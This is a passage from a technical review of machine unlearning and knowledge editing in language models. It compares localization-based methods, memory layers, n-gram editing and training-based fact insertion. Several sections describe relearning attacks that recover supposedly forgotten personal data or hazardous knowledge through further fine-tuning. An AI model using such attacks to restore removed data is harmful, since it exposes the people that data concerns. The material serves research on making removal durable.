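Suppose two storage weights change by 0.9 and 0.3, and three other weights change by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a storage weight with one of the others, and the storage weight changed more in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A method that ignored location would get 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues calculated several scores for each method and reported whichever gave the highest AUC. Some of these scores measure whether unlearning reverses the change made when the model learned the data.

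They tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO, a version of negative preference optimization that adjusts for answer length and doesn't compare the model with its original. They also ran an oracle, which used gradient difference and could change only the weights that held the forget set. The table shows the results for the 1B model when the forget set contained email addresses. The retain set always contained a different kind of data from the forget set. The middle columns give the percentage of tokens in the right answers that the model still predicted correctly.

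| Method | Localization precision | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 |

The oracle's high precision was guaranteed, since it could change only the storage weights. Its precision is probably below 1 because some of those weights hardly moved. The scores near 0.5 are more informative, but they don't show that these methods would fail to find knowledge a model had learned normally. AlphaEdit and MemFlex select whole layers or modules, while LACUNA scatters each group's weights at random through the network. A classifier trained to recognize the assigned weights did only slightly better than guessing, so the finished model may contain very little information about their location.

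SimNPO removed most of the email addresses from the model's answers and kept all the data in the retain set, even though it updated the storage weights almost like any others. LACUNA's results therefore partly support the sceptics when judged on outputs alone.

### What leaked after further training

To test whether the forgotten data could be recovered, Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model to answer questions about a separate group of people whose details it had also memorized. They then asked for each forgotten person's data 200 times and counted the people whose data appeared at least once. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set.

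The pattern didn't hold everywhere. On phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, although its precision was at most 0.516. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, which Boglioni and colleagues can't explain. SimNPO and the oracle also tended to leak data about the same people, and in one comparison of driver's licences the overlap was complete. Some records may be harder to remove, whichever weights a method changes.

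Part of the ranking may have a simpler explanation, which is that the methods hadn't removed the information equally well before the attack. After AlphaEdit, the 1B model still predicted 63.2% of the email tokens, compared with 17.7% after SimNPO and 1.6% after the oracle, so much of AlphaEdit's "leak" may never have gone away. On the two kinds of numbers, where SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant, both had started below 7% in the 1B model. But this can't explain the whole ranking, because MemFlex and the oracle both started at 1.6% on email addresses in the 7B model, and MemFlex still leaked more.

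The attack was also narrow, because it trained only the last two layers. The oracle could not update those layers, so it had to change the information that reached them. If SimNPO could update them, as is usual in fine-tuning, some of its unlearning may have happened there, where the attack could easily undo it. A method restricted to random weights in the lower layers would have had the same protection as the oracle.

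Boglioni and colleagues don't report such a control, or results for gradient difference applied to the whole model. The oracle uses a different loss from the other methods and also updates different weights, so we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from updating the right ones.

The same doubt applies to side effects. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered MMLU by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5. But the oracle could change only about 15% of the eligible weights, and restricting the update to any 15% might have prevented much of the damage.

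### Why retraining could undo one change and not another

There is still good reason to expect location to affect how long removal lasts. In the earlier example about an invented author, a model had learned an answer by adding (0, 3) to the value vector of one entry. Subtracting (0, 3) from that vector removed the answer, but so did subtracting (0, 6) from the value vector of a second entry.

Suppose someone trains the model on ordinary text that activates the second entry but never the first. The first vector gets no gradient, so a removal made there lasts. If the removal changed the second vector instead, that entry gives the wrong output on ordinary text. Training corrects the error by adding back up to (0, 6), and the answer returns even though the text never mentioned the author.

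Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, make this argument for individual weights and use it to predict which unlearned models will relearn. For the weight W_ij, which multiplies input j, they estimate its importance to the forget set and the retain set as

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j}$$

Here x^f_j and x^r_j measure how active input j is on each set. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) If D contains the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, their score is

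$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

A high score means that unlearning concentrated on weights that matter much more to the forget set. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between this score and the amount of relearning was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. The score mostly separates methods that change selected weights from methods that change all weights slightly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks methods within the second group poorly.

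They also tried setting the weights that looked important only to the forget set to zero. On TOFU, they retrained Llama 3.2 1B on a mixture of forgotten and retained questions and measured extraction strength:

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | General utility after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.597 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.600 |
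| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.601 |
| Selective pruning by Chen and colleagues | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.526 |

Pruning limited the relearning but left the model less useful. This loss of usefulness was clearer in Qwen 2.5 14B, where a stronger version cut accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%. Accuracy stayed there after training on retained data, but the MMLU score had fallen from 78.8% to 66.8%.

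Two other papers apply a similar idea to directions within a layer's activations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that unlearning should target minor components, the directions in which activations vary little. Among models that had forgotten equally well, those unlearned this way recovered less of the lost knowledge when retrained. *RepSelect* (2026) also confines its changes to low-variance directions. In its biology tests, retraining brought a Llama 3.1 8B model treated with NPO back to 0.511, almost the 0.517 of a model that had never been unlearned.

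None of these methods requires knowing where the model stored the knowledge. They are designed to find weights or directions that later training won't change, and the weights that store the knowledge qualify only if the model doesn't use them much when processing ordinary text. That might be true for a fact about an invented author, but it won't be for many useful skills.

### Knowledge that shares structure

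Researchers call two bodies of knowledge entangled when a network uses much of the same structure for both. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether entanglement makes unlearning more damaging. They trained six versions of a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, applying selective gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The masking reserves a few weights for biology. They left those weights in place, because they used the masking only to vary how much biology overlapped with other knowledge.

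Three measures of the models' final-layer states confirmed that more masking separated biology further from the rest, with the biggest change between 40% and 60% masking. Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from all six models using three methods: weighted gradient ascent, RMU, and a method that moves the weights as far as possible from their original values while training on retained text.

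They compared the damage to retained knowledge once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With gradient ascent and RMU, the damage was about four times lower in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With the third method it was only 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. The damage also didn't always fall as separation increased, since under RMU the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones.

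Medicine, chemistry and earth science are harder to protect because they are closer to biology. Gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage to these subjects in the separated models, but there was no clear difference with RMU.

Unlike earlier studies of entanglement, the experiment holds the data and unlearning methods constant. It can't completely isolate the effect of entanglement, though, because gradient masking also gives biology its own weights, and a gradient-based method may concentrate on those weights even when their location isn't specified. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training could have changed other properties of the models. They also measured only the damage done by unlearning, not whether the biology knowledge came back.

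These results are discouraging for removing a skill such as finding software vulnerabilities, which draws on ordinary programming ability. A search that correctly found the weights behind the skill would find many that the model needs for other work, and changing them would impair that work. Further training on ordinary code would also keep activating these weights, which, by the argument of Chen and colleagues, would make the change less likely to last.

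RMU already removes less knowledge when the retained material overlaps with the material to be forgotten. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* tested RMU with a retain set from the same domain as the forget set, and the model kept much more of its hazardous knowledge at a similar level of general ability.

Overlap within the forget set can have the opposite effect. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that before unlearning, models recalled more entangled facts about Harry Potter better than less entangled ones. After unlearning with a form of gradient ascent, the more entangled facts were the least likely to survive, probably because each step on one fact also disturbed the others. After unlearning with a method that replaces specific answers with generic ones, they were still somewhat easier to recall. So the parts of a skill might be easier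 to remove together, even if the skill is hard to separate from everything else.

### Why the two oracle experiments disagree

Lee and colleagues gave unlearning methods the true location and found no benefit. Boglioni and colleagues did the same and found a large one. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Trade-off between forgetting and retention | Forgetting, retention and leakage after further training |
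| Where the forget set is | A random 10% of feed-forward value vectors | Three random sets of 5% of individual weights, in attention and feed-forward layers |
| How the model learned it | Fine-tuning on the forget set, after the retain set | Continued pretraining, mixed with ordinary text |
| Where the retain set is | Anywhere in the model | Three other sets of 5% of the weights |
| Objective at the true location | Four objectives, one at a time | Gradient difference |
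| Comparison | Same objective on random vectors | Other unlearning methods |

The difference in outcome could explain the conflict on its own, since Lee and colleagues' random vectors may have only cancelled knowledge that retraining would have brought back. But it can't fully explain the leaks in LACUNA, where the attack left the lower layers unchanged and so couldn't undo a change made there.

The conflict could also be explained by a missing control. LACUNA did not test gradient difference on random weights. If that had leaked as little as the oracle, there would be no evidence that the true location mattered, and the two experiments would agree.

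*Storage Is Not Strategy* partly answers this by comparing ways of choosing weights on LACUNA while keeping the objective the same. Its method estimates how the planned update to each group of weights would affect both forgetting and retained knowledge, and it can revise the selection once during training. With NPO, it beat three other selection methods by 0.43 to 0.85 on a score calculated as forgetting minus damage. So choosing the weights well seems to matter, even with the objective fixed. But the score doesn't measure leakage, and the paper compares the method with other selection methods, not with the true location.

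The paper also gives reasons to doubt that the storage weights are the best choice. On questions based on TOFU, the researchers selected weights separately for NPO and SimNPO, two closely related objectives, and the two selections shared only about a quarter of their weights. The knowledge was in the same place for both, so location alone can't determine which weights are best. In another experiment, the researchers knew which set of parameters they had used to write each of 36 synthetic facts. Unlearning through that set gave the better result for only 17 facts, while unlearning through LoRA did so for 35, apparently regardless of where the fact was.

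The way the models learned the data may also matter. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) applied NPO to two models that process images and text, and found that knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed much faster than knowledge from pretraining. If Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned facts were just as fragile, updating almost any set of vectors might have removed them. LACUNA's continued pretraining is closer to how models normally learn, although ordinary training doesn't confine learning about a person to a preselected 5% of the weights. Neither group varied the training method to test whether it affects removal.

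LACUNA also stores information about the people to keep in different weights from information about the people to forget, which gives the oracle an advantage on retention. Lee and colleagues had trained all the weights on the retain set, so both their true location and their random vectors held some knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. LACUNA uses different kinds of data for the two sets because some methods did poorly when the sets were alike, whereas Lee and colleagues used similar questions about authors for both.

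The unit of storage seems less likely to be the cause. Scattered weights reach almost every entry in every feed-forward layer, so a random selection of them should cancel a fact at least as well as a random selection of whole value vectors. Boglioni and colleagues found in early tests that models memorized about equally well in scattered weights and in complete neurons and attention heads, but they didn't test whether removal works equally well from both.

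One experiment on LACUNA could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would run gradient difference on the true location, on an equally large random set of weights in the same layers, and on the whole model, stopping each run at the same level of forgetting. They would then retrain all the weights and count the leaks. If updating the random set led to no more leaks than updating the true location, the oracle's advantage would come from limiting the update or keeping it out of the last layers. If it led to more, that would be direct evidence that updating the storage weights makes removal last, at least for facts the researchers had inserted themselves.

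## Whether the same tools add new knowledge without forgetting

A model retrieves the Space Needle's city through a chain of steps, and breaking one step that the answer depends on is enough to prevent retrieval. Adding a fact takes more, because the change has to supply the content and connect it to the model's existing knowledge, so that the model can also use the fact in reasoning and in answers to rephrased questions. The change must also leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact, which is the only one of these requirements that removal shares.

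Removing a fact thoroughly requires finding every place in the model that holds it, whereas inserting one requires only a single good place. This is because a fact is usable if even one reliable route leads to it, and it is not fully removed until every route is gone.

Language models seem able to store new knowledge in many different sets of weights. In experiments by Chang et al. and Lee et al., and in LACUNA, models memorized new material in randomly chosen weights, although LACUNA's models needed a large enough share of the weights to do so.

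So adding knowledge without forgetting may depend more on reserving parameters that other text rarely uses than on finding where the model keeps its existing knowledge. If so, a model with a separate memory for new facts should forget less than one that stores everything in shared weights, and it should hardly matter where in that memory the new facts go. Recent experiments support the first prediction much better than the second.

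### Sparse memory finetuning

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer. A memory layer has a very large number of slots, each with a trained key and value. For each token, it computes a query q(x) from the current state, finds the k slots whose keys match the query best, and ignores the rest:

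$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i$$

Here I is the set of selected slots, v_i is a slot's value, and s_i is the strength of its match, scaled so that the strengths add up to 1. A further step then adjusts y to the input. The layer had a million slots and searched them four times per token, selecting 32 each time, so at most 128 slots contributed to the layer's output for any token.

Training only the memory layer doesn't prevent forgetting. Some slots help with grammar or broad subject matter, and new text uses those slots too. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots by TF-IDF, a score from document search that is high for words that one document uses often and others seldom use. For slot i, the score is

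$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}$$

where c(i) counts how often the new batch of text retrieves the slot, |B| is the number of background batches, and n(i) is the number of those that retrieve the slot at least once. The background was 1,000 batches of general web text. Training updates the values of the t highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

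The table gives an example with invented numbers and natural logarithms.

| Slot | Share of the new batch's retrievals | Background batches that use the slot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.05 × ln(1001/1001) = 0 |
| B | 2.0% | 9 of 1,000 | 0.02 × ln(1001/10) = 0.092 |
| C | 3.0% | 499 of 1,000 | 0.03 × ln(1001/500) = 0.021 |
| D | 0.2% | 0 of 1,000 | 0.002 × ln(1001/1) = 0.014 |

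If training could update only two slots, it would change B and C. A ranking by use alone would pick A and C, even though all the background text depends on A. Slot D is the least risky to change, but the new text hardly retrieves it, so anything written there would have little effect.

In the main test, the model learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. It saw one fact at a time, as a batch of paraphrases, and sparse memory finetuning updated 500 slots per batch. The researchers measured forgetting by the model's F1 score, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, on another question set, NaturalQuestions. The score fell by 89% after full finetuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

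Those percentages overstate the difference somewhat. The ordinary model's score on NaturalQuestions started at only about 0.14 out of 1, so the 89% fall is a loss of about 0.12. The methods also used different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Sparse memory finetuning used plain gradient descent, while the other two used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. When all three methods used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less. When all three used gradient descent, LoRA's score on NaturalQuestions fell only to 0.09, but LoRA scored just 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method.

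In a second test, the model was trained on 1,824 passages from the Wikipedia documents that 100 factual questions were based on. This time, full finetuning and LoRA taught the model as much as sparse memory finetuning did, but they again caused more forgetting.

But a separate memory wasn't enough to prevent forgetting. Finetuning the whole model, including the memory layer, caused much more forgetting than any of the memory-only updates. Updating every retrieved slot taught the model about as much as updating the top 500, but caused more forgetting. Ranking slots by use alone also increased forgetting, and the difference was larger when training could change only 50 slots. Forgetting also rose when Lin and colleagues used the quiz questions themselves as the background text.

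They also looked for slots that a question shares with every paraphrase of the fact behind it. They usually found 100 to 500, often at the boundaries of names, which fits the causal tracing finding that the subject's last token is important. Even here, a fact is spread over many slots, though updating a small part of them can be enough to produce the new answer. For a question about the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, 169 slots were shared, and updating 25 was enough for a right answer.

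The second prediction fails in its simple form because the choice of slots affects forgetting. But slots can be chosen usefully by which text retrieves them, without knowing where the model stores related facts. A random selection among the retrieved slots would have been a valuable control, because random selections did well in Lee and colleagues' unlearning experiments.

### Choosing slots compared with choosing weights to unlearn

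Like MemFlex's contrast between forget and retain gradients, the TF-IDF score is meant to find parameters that matter mainly to the target text. It takes little compute because it needs only counts. But counts have no direction, so if two facts use the same slot, the score can't show whether they need similar changes or opposite ones.

A cruder contrast helps here, even though Lee and colleagues found that MemFlex chose no better than chance. I suspect the architecture explains the difference. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, hundreds of entries respond to a typical input, and changing almost any of them affects retained text somewhat. Changing a slot in a memory layer affects only text that retrieves it. This should also make removal last, because later training on ordinary text gives no gradient to slots that the text doesn't retrieve.

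Most existing models have no memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to an already trained model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, by replacing three of its feed-forward layers. They then trained the new layers on general conversations until the model produced coherent text again. Removing the original layers also removes any facts they held, and a short round of training on conversations is unlikely to restore those facts.

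They tried a second way of scoring slots, taken from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution differs from another. If p_i is a slot's share of the new batch's retrievals and q_i is its share of background use, the score is p_i log(p_i / q_i). Writing q_i as (n(i) + 1)/Z, where Z is the sum of n(j) + 1 over all slots, shows how the two scores are related:

$$p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} = \underbrace{p_i \log\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}}_{\text{TF-IDF}} + \; p_i \log\frac{p_i Z}{|B|+1}$$

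The extra term favours slots that the new batch uses heavily. In the example above, suppose slot A accounts for 1% of background use. The KL scores are then 0.106 for B, 0.080 for A, 0.054 for C and 0.011 for D, so training would update B and A. The KL score can select a slot that all other text depends on if the new text uses it more than usual.

This could explain why the KL version forgot slightly more than TF-IDF after training on TriviaQA, although Goyal and colleagues instead suggest that the training signal conflicted with the score. On the other dataset, SimpleQA, the KL version was more stable. Both versions learned new facts within a few hundred steps, with little loss elsewhere.

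With full finetuning, their only other method, the model learned little and got worse at mathematics problems. Models had learned well with full finetuning in the 2025 experiments once the researchers tuned the learning rate, so a weak baseline may explain part of the difference. The follow-up shows that sparse updates can work in a small retrofitted model, but it adds no evidence that they beat LoRA.

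### Writing facts into a memory indexed by words

A memory layer retrieves slots based on the model's internal state, whereas the conditional memory in some recent models looks up vectors by the words themselves. At each token, the model looks up the sequences (n-grams) formed by the last two, three and four tokens and adds the vectors stored for them. At "Needle" in "height of the Space Needle", the lookups would include "Space Needle" and "the Space Needle", if each word is one token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have memories of this general kind. When DeepSeek's researchers switched off the memory in their original design, Engram, factual knowledge suffered much more than the ability to use information in the prompt.

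Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, use this memory for editing. Their test model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, has 68.5 billion parameters, of which 31.4 billion are in n-gram vectors. For each batch of facts, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes four more ways of asking about each fact, because different wordings trigger different n-grams.
2. Gradient descent finds a vector δ that makes the model give the new answer in all these wordings when added to the memory's output at the subject's last token.
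3. A single calculation divides the required changes among the n-gram vectors, for all the facts in the batch together.

The third step minimizes

$$\lVert AU - B \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2, \qquad U = (A^\top A + \Lambda)^{-1} A^\top B$$

Each row of A represents a wording and each column an n-gram, and an entry is 1 if the wording triggers the n-gram. B contains the desired changes, and u_j is the change to n-gram j. The penalty λ_j is larger for short or common n-grams, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of these penalties.

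This is the formula of MEMIT, the mass-editing method, but transposed. The 1s in A replace the keys, and Λ replaces the statistics on old facts. The second step follows ROME's search for a target value. So the mathematics of editing carries over to the new architecture almost unchanged, with the advantage that anyone can see which n-grams a wording triggers.

Suppose one wording triggers two n-grams, a common one with a penalty of 0.4 and a rare one with a penalty of 0.1. The solution changes the common n-gram's vector by about 0.19δ and the rare one's by 0.74δ. Together, these changes produce 93% of the desired change δ, mostly through the rare n-gram, which seldom appears in other text.

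The table shows results after 2,000 edits from CounterFact. The first two columns give the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The third gives the percentage of prompts about other subjects on which the model still preferred the right answer.

| Method | Original wording | Unseen wording | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
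| Fine-tuning one feed-forward layer | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| MoEEdit, a locate-then-edit method | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning n-gram vectors at every token | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 |
| Fine-tuning n-gram vectors at the subject | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| The same, with four extra wordings | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of the n-gram vectors at the subject protected other subjects just as well as EngramEdit did, so most of that protection seems to come from where the update is made. Most of the success on unseen wordings comes from the extra wordings. EngramEdit's calculation of the update mattered more on ZsRE, another collection of facts, where EngramEdit scored 93.7 on unseen wordings and fine-tuning with the same extra wordings scored 64.2.

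Training the vectors at every token did much worse. That version also changed table entries that several n-grams can share, so token position may not fully explain the worse result. Localization research still contributed here, since the focus on the subject's last token comes from Meng and colleagues' editing work.

A memory indexed by words can also miss an edit when a question is worded differently. About 2% of the unseen wordings triggered none of the n-grams updated for their fact, and these accounted for half of all failures on unseen wordings. An edit to a person's record might well fail if the question describes the person instead of naming them.

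The memory isn't isolated from other knowledge either. More than 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions involved an updated n-gram. On ZsRE, EngramEdit turned right answers into wrong ones on 5.3% of the unrelated questions, compared with 2.3% for MoEEdit. EngramEdit kept about 87% of the previously correct answers. After 5,000 edits, the model retained over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. Most of the decline was in a task that involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

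EngramEdit stores its changes separately from the original table. When Cai and colleagues disabled the changes for a fact, the model on average went back to preferring the old answer. This is harmless for updating a fact, and even convenient, because the edit can be reversed. If EngramEdit were used for unlearning, it would only suppress the old fact, which is still there.

### What repeated updates do to other knowledge

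Most models have neither kind of memory, and editing them means changing weights that other facts use. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation of why many small edits do so much damage. A model's internal states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. They compare the size of an edit's effect in direction k with the usual size of the state in that direction:

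$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\text{RMS}(h_k)}$$

Here c_k is the shift the edit causes in direction k, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the state's component in that direction. A shift of 0.02 is negligible in a direction where the standard deviation is 5, but it is twice the standard deviation in a direction where that is 0.01. Repeated shifts can add up.

The explanation fits MEMIT and ROME better than AlphaEdit. As edits accumulated, larger values of R_k were associated with worse recall of the edited facts for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86). For AlphaEdit, which avoids directions that protected facts use, the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. The argument also doesn't establish that the weak directions carry anything important.

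Most editors perform badly in practice. Ren and colleagues had models answer in free text and used another model to judge the answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for ROME and an older method, MEND, fell close to zero as edits from ZsRE accumulated. AlphaEdit remained usable, scoring 69.5% on the edited questions and 55.5% on rephrasings. It had scored 98.9% in its original CounterFact experiments, where the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one.

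An editing method that seems safe after a few edits can do serious damage after more. In a version of Llama trained for step-by-step reasoning, ROME lowered accuracy on mathematics by only 2.7 points after 10 edits, but accuracy was almost zero after 100. AlphaEdit left accuracy nearly unchanged after both 10 and 100 edits.

SCR, a retrieval method, did better than every method that changes parameters. It keeps new facts as text and adds relevant ones to the prompt, which makes updates fast but slows down answering. It isn't knowledge insertion as defined here, since the facts never enter the parameters, but it may be all a developer needs to handle a list of changed facts.

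Ordinary fine-tuning can also corrupt facts that nobody meant to change. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 432,562 facts, linking those that share an entity. They used LoRA to teach models false facts, such as "Lyon is the capital of France". They then measured the flip rate, the share of previously right answers that became wrong, at distances of one to five links from the false facts.

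Facts with widely referenced answers flipped more often than facts with obscure ones. This was unexpected because earlier studies found that models have more trouble learning and retaining rare facts. Updates to popular facts also tended to do more damage, but this was clear only in Qwen3.5 9B. Similar names explained few of the errors.

Calling this "propagation" suggests that errors travel along the links of the graph, and I'm not sure that they do. With no protection, Qwen3.5 9B's flip rate was 93.9% at one link and 74.6% at five. In a separate test with 100 CounterFact updates at once, the model flipped 89.9% of its previously correct answers to questions that shared no entity with the updates. Zhang and colleagues used 50 unrelated questions to check the main experiments for general collapse, but the batch test result looks much more like broad damage than local spread.

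The proposed remedy, PopAnchor, penalizes changes in the model's answers to a small set of popular facts. It lowered the average flip rate for Qwen3.5 9B from 79.8% to 68.0%, compared with 74.7% when random facts were used instead. On a batch of edits from another dataset, MQuAKE, the rate fell from 89.7% to 41.4%. These error rates are still far too high for practical use. The popular facts serve as a retain set, so designers of unlearning methods could choose retained examples the same way.

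Popular facts may be a problem for reserved memories too. Background text would often retrieve their slots or n-grams, so TF-IDF would give those slots low scores and EngramEdit would penalize changes to those n-grams. That protects existing knowledge but makes it harder to add new facts about a well-known entity.

### Reasoning from the new fact

A model that can recite a new fact may still fail to reason from it. Ren and colleagues test this with questions that depend on an edit through an alias, a reversed relation or a further step. After all the edits, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 8.6% of these correctly with AlphaEdit. In the reasoning version of Llama, no parameter editor exceeded 18% even after a single edit, while SCR reached 41.9%. The edited model could sometimes produce the new answer as its next word but returned to the old fact while reasoning.

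Cai and colleagues used MQuAKE, whose questions combine two to four facts. In one example, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the UK's head of state. The model must then name the head of state of Santos's country. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning first.

| Method | 2 facts | 3 facts | 4 facts |
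|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer, direct answer | 7.9 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| EngramEdit, direct answer | 9.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, written reasoning | 12.6 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| EngramEdit, written reasoning | 36.9 | 20.1 | 15.1 |

Overall, EngramEdit scored about 25% when the model wrote out its reasoning, roughly three times the next-best result, but it had no clear advantage when the model answered directly. This is probably because of the lookup. The model can use the edit about the UK only when a triggering phrase appears in the text, and "United Kingdom" never appears in a direct answer. Writing out the intermediate step puts the phrase in the text, so the model can use the edit. The scoring was also lenient, since a case counted if the model answered any one version of the question correctly.

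The experiments on sparse memory finetuning measure only recall of the new facts. Lin and colleagues hope to extend the method to skills such as coding, where looking up a stored fact helps little, but they haven't tested that.

The best results on reasoning come from a method that doesn't locate knowledge in the model. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented events for 2030 to 2035, such as elections, typhoons and World Cups. Because the events are fictional but plausible, models can't have read about them, and learning them rarely contradicts what a model already knows. Their method, SYNAPSE, uses a stronger model to write news articles about the events, along with questions that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. The preferred answer includes the reasoning, and the rejected one is outdated, invented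 or an unnecessary refusal. Training on these pairs makes the preferred answers more likely.

To insert 542 facts, they used 210 articles and about 28,000 question pairs, or roughly 50 pairs per fact. They added an equal amount of general preference data to preserve other abilities. Total accuracy was as follows, with the best results for methods that put the facts in the prompt:

| Model | Facts in the prompt | SYNAPSE |
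|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 73.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7% | 79.1% |

Putting facts in the prompt worked better than SYNAPSE for recalling single facts, answering about 91% correctly, but it got only 33% right on questions about an event's consequences, where SYNAPSE had its main advantage. An answer to these questions counted as correct if it named one relevant event and the correct trend, so general knowledge about typhoons could have helped. That knowledge can't fully explain SYNAPSE's results, because LoRA and single-layer fine-tuning averaged only 12% overall when trained on the same questions and preferred answers.

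SYNAPSE was weaker on exact numbers, which accounted for 64% of the cases where putting facts in the prompt gave the better answer. Adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt fixed this, so training and retrieval seem to complement each other.

The protection against forgetting came from the training data. Llama's accuracy on a hard general exam fell from 44.5% to 40.4% without the general data and to 43.8% with it. Olmo's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points with the general data. Zheng and colleagues also inserted 100 false facts from a corrected version of MQuAKE. On questions whose answers should have stayed the same, a model trained on neither the edits nor the facts to keep scored 54%. Training only on the edits lowered accuracy to 10%, while including examples of facts to keep brought it back to 52%. On new questions whose answers should have changed, the model got about three quarters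 right (the paper gives both 75% and 77%).

These results limit the case for reserved places. A developer can insert knowledge into shared weights and get useful reasoning from it, with enough varied text about each fact and enough other material to prevent forgetting. A reserved memory may reduce the need for that other material, but it doesn't replace the varied text. EngramEdit needed extra wordings, and sparse memory finetuning used batches of paraphrases. The accuracy figures from Cai and colleagues and from Zheng and colleagues aren't comparable, because they come from different questions and models.

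### Learning and unlearning in one system

*Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) uses localization both to train a network on one task after another and to handle deletion requests in between. Its method, LwU, averages each weight's squared gradient separately over the data to keep and the data to delete, then divides each average by a cutoff to get a score. LwU assigns a weight to the keep or delete side only if its score for that side is above 1 and more than m times its score for the other.

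With m = 2 and invented scores, four weights would be treated like this:

| Score on data to keep | Score on data to delete | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 | Freeze, apart from later repairs |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | Reset to fresh random values |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | Gradient ascent on the data to delete, without the part that would affect retained data |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Leave free for new tasks |

The comparison resembles those in MemFlex and *WAGLE*. Squaring the gradients discards their direction, which the third treatment takes into account again. After a deletion, a copy of the earlier model guides the repair of retained abilities.

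The reset weights become available for new tasks, so each deletion makes room for learning. Large language models probably don't lack room, though. Liu and colleagues found many directions in a Llama layer that ordinary text hardly uses, and the harder problem is connecting new knowledge to old.

Vahedifar and colleagues report that LwU matched or outperformed the strongest alternatives at both learning and unlearning. They worked mainly with ResNet-18, a small network, on standard labelled image datasets, and also used recordings from remotely controlled robots. The results suggest that one pair of scores can guide both kinds of update, and that learning and deletion can alternate without either undoing the other's results. Researchers can also retrain a small network from scratch without the deleted data and compare the outcome directly, which is rarely practical with a language model.

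However, an image classifier has a separate output for each class, so when LwU deletes a whole class, it can block that output in the copy that guides the repair. A language model has no output reserved for the Space Needle's location. It must stop giving "Seattle" as the answer to one question but keep using the word everywhere else. Deleting individual images or part of a class is a closer comparison, because the label stays in use.

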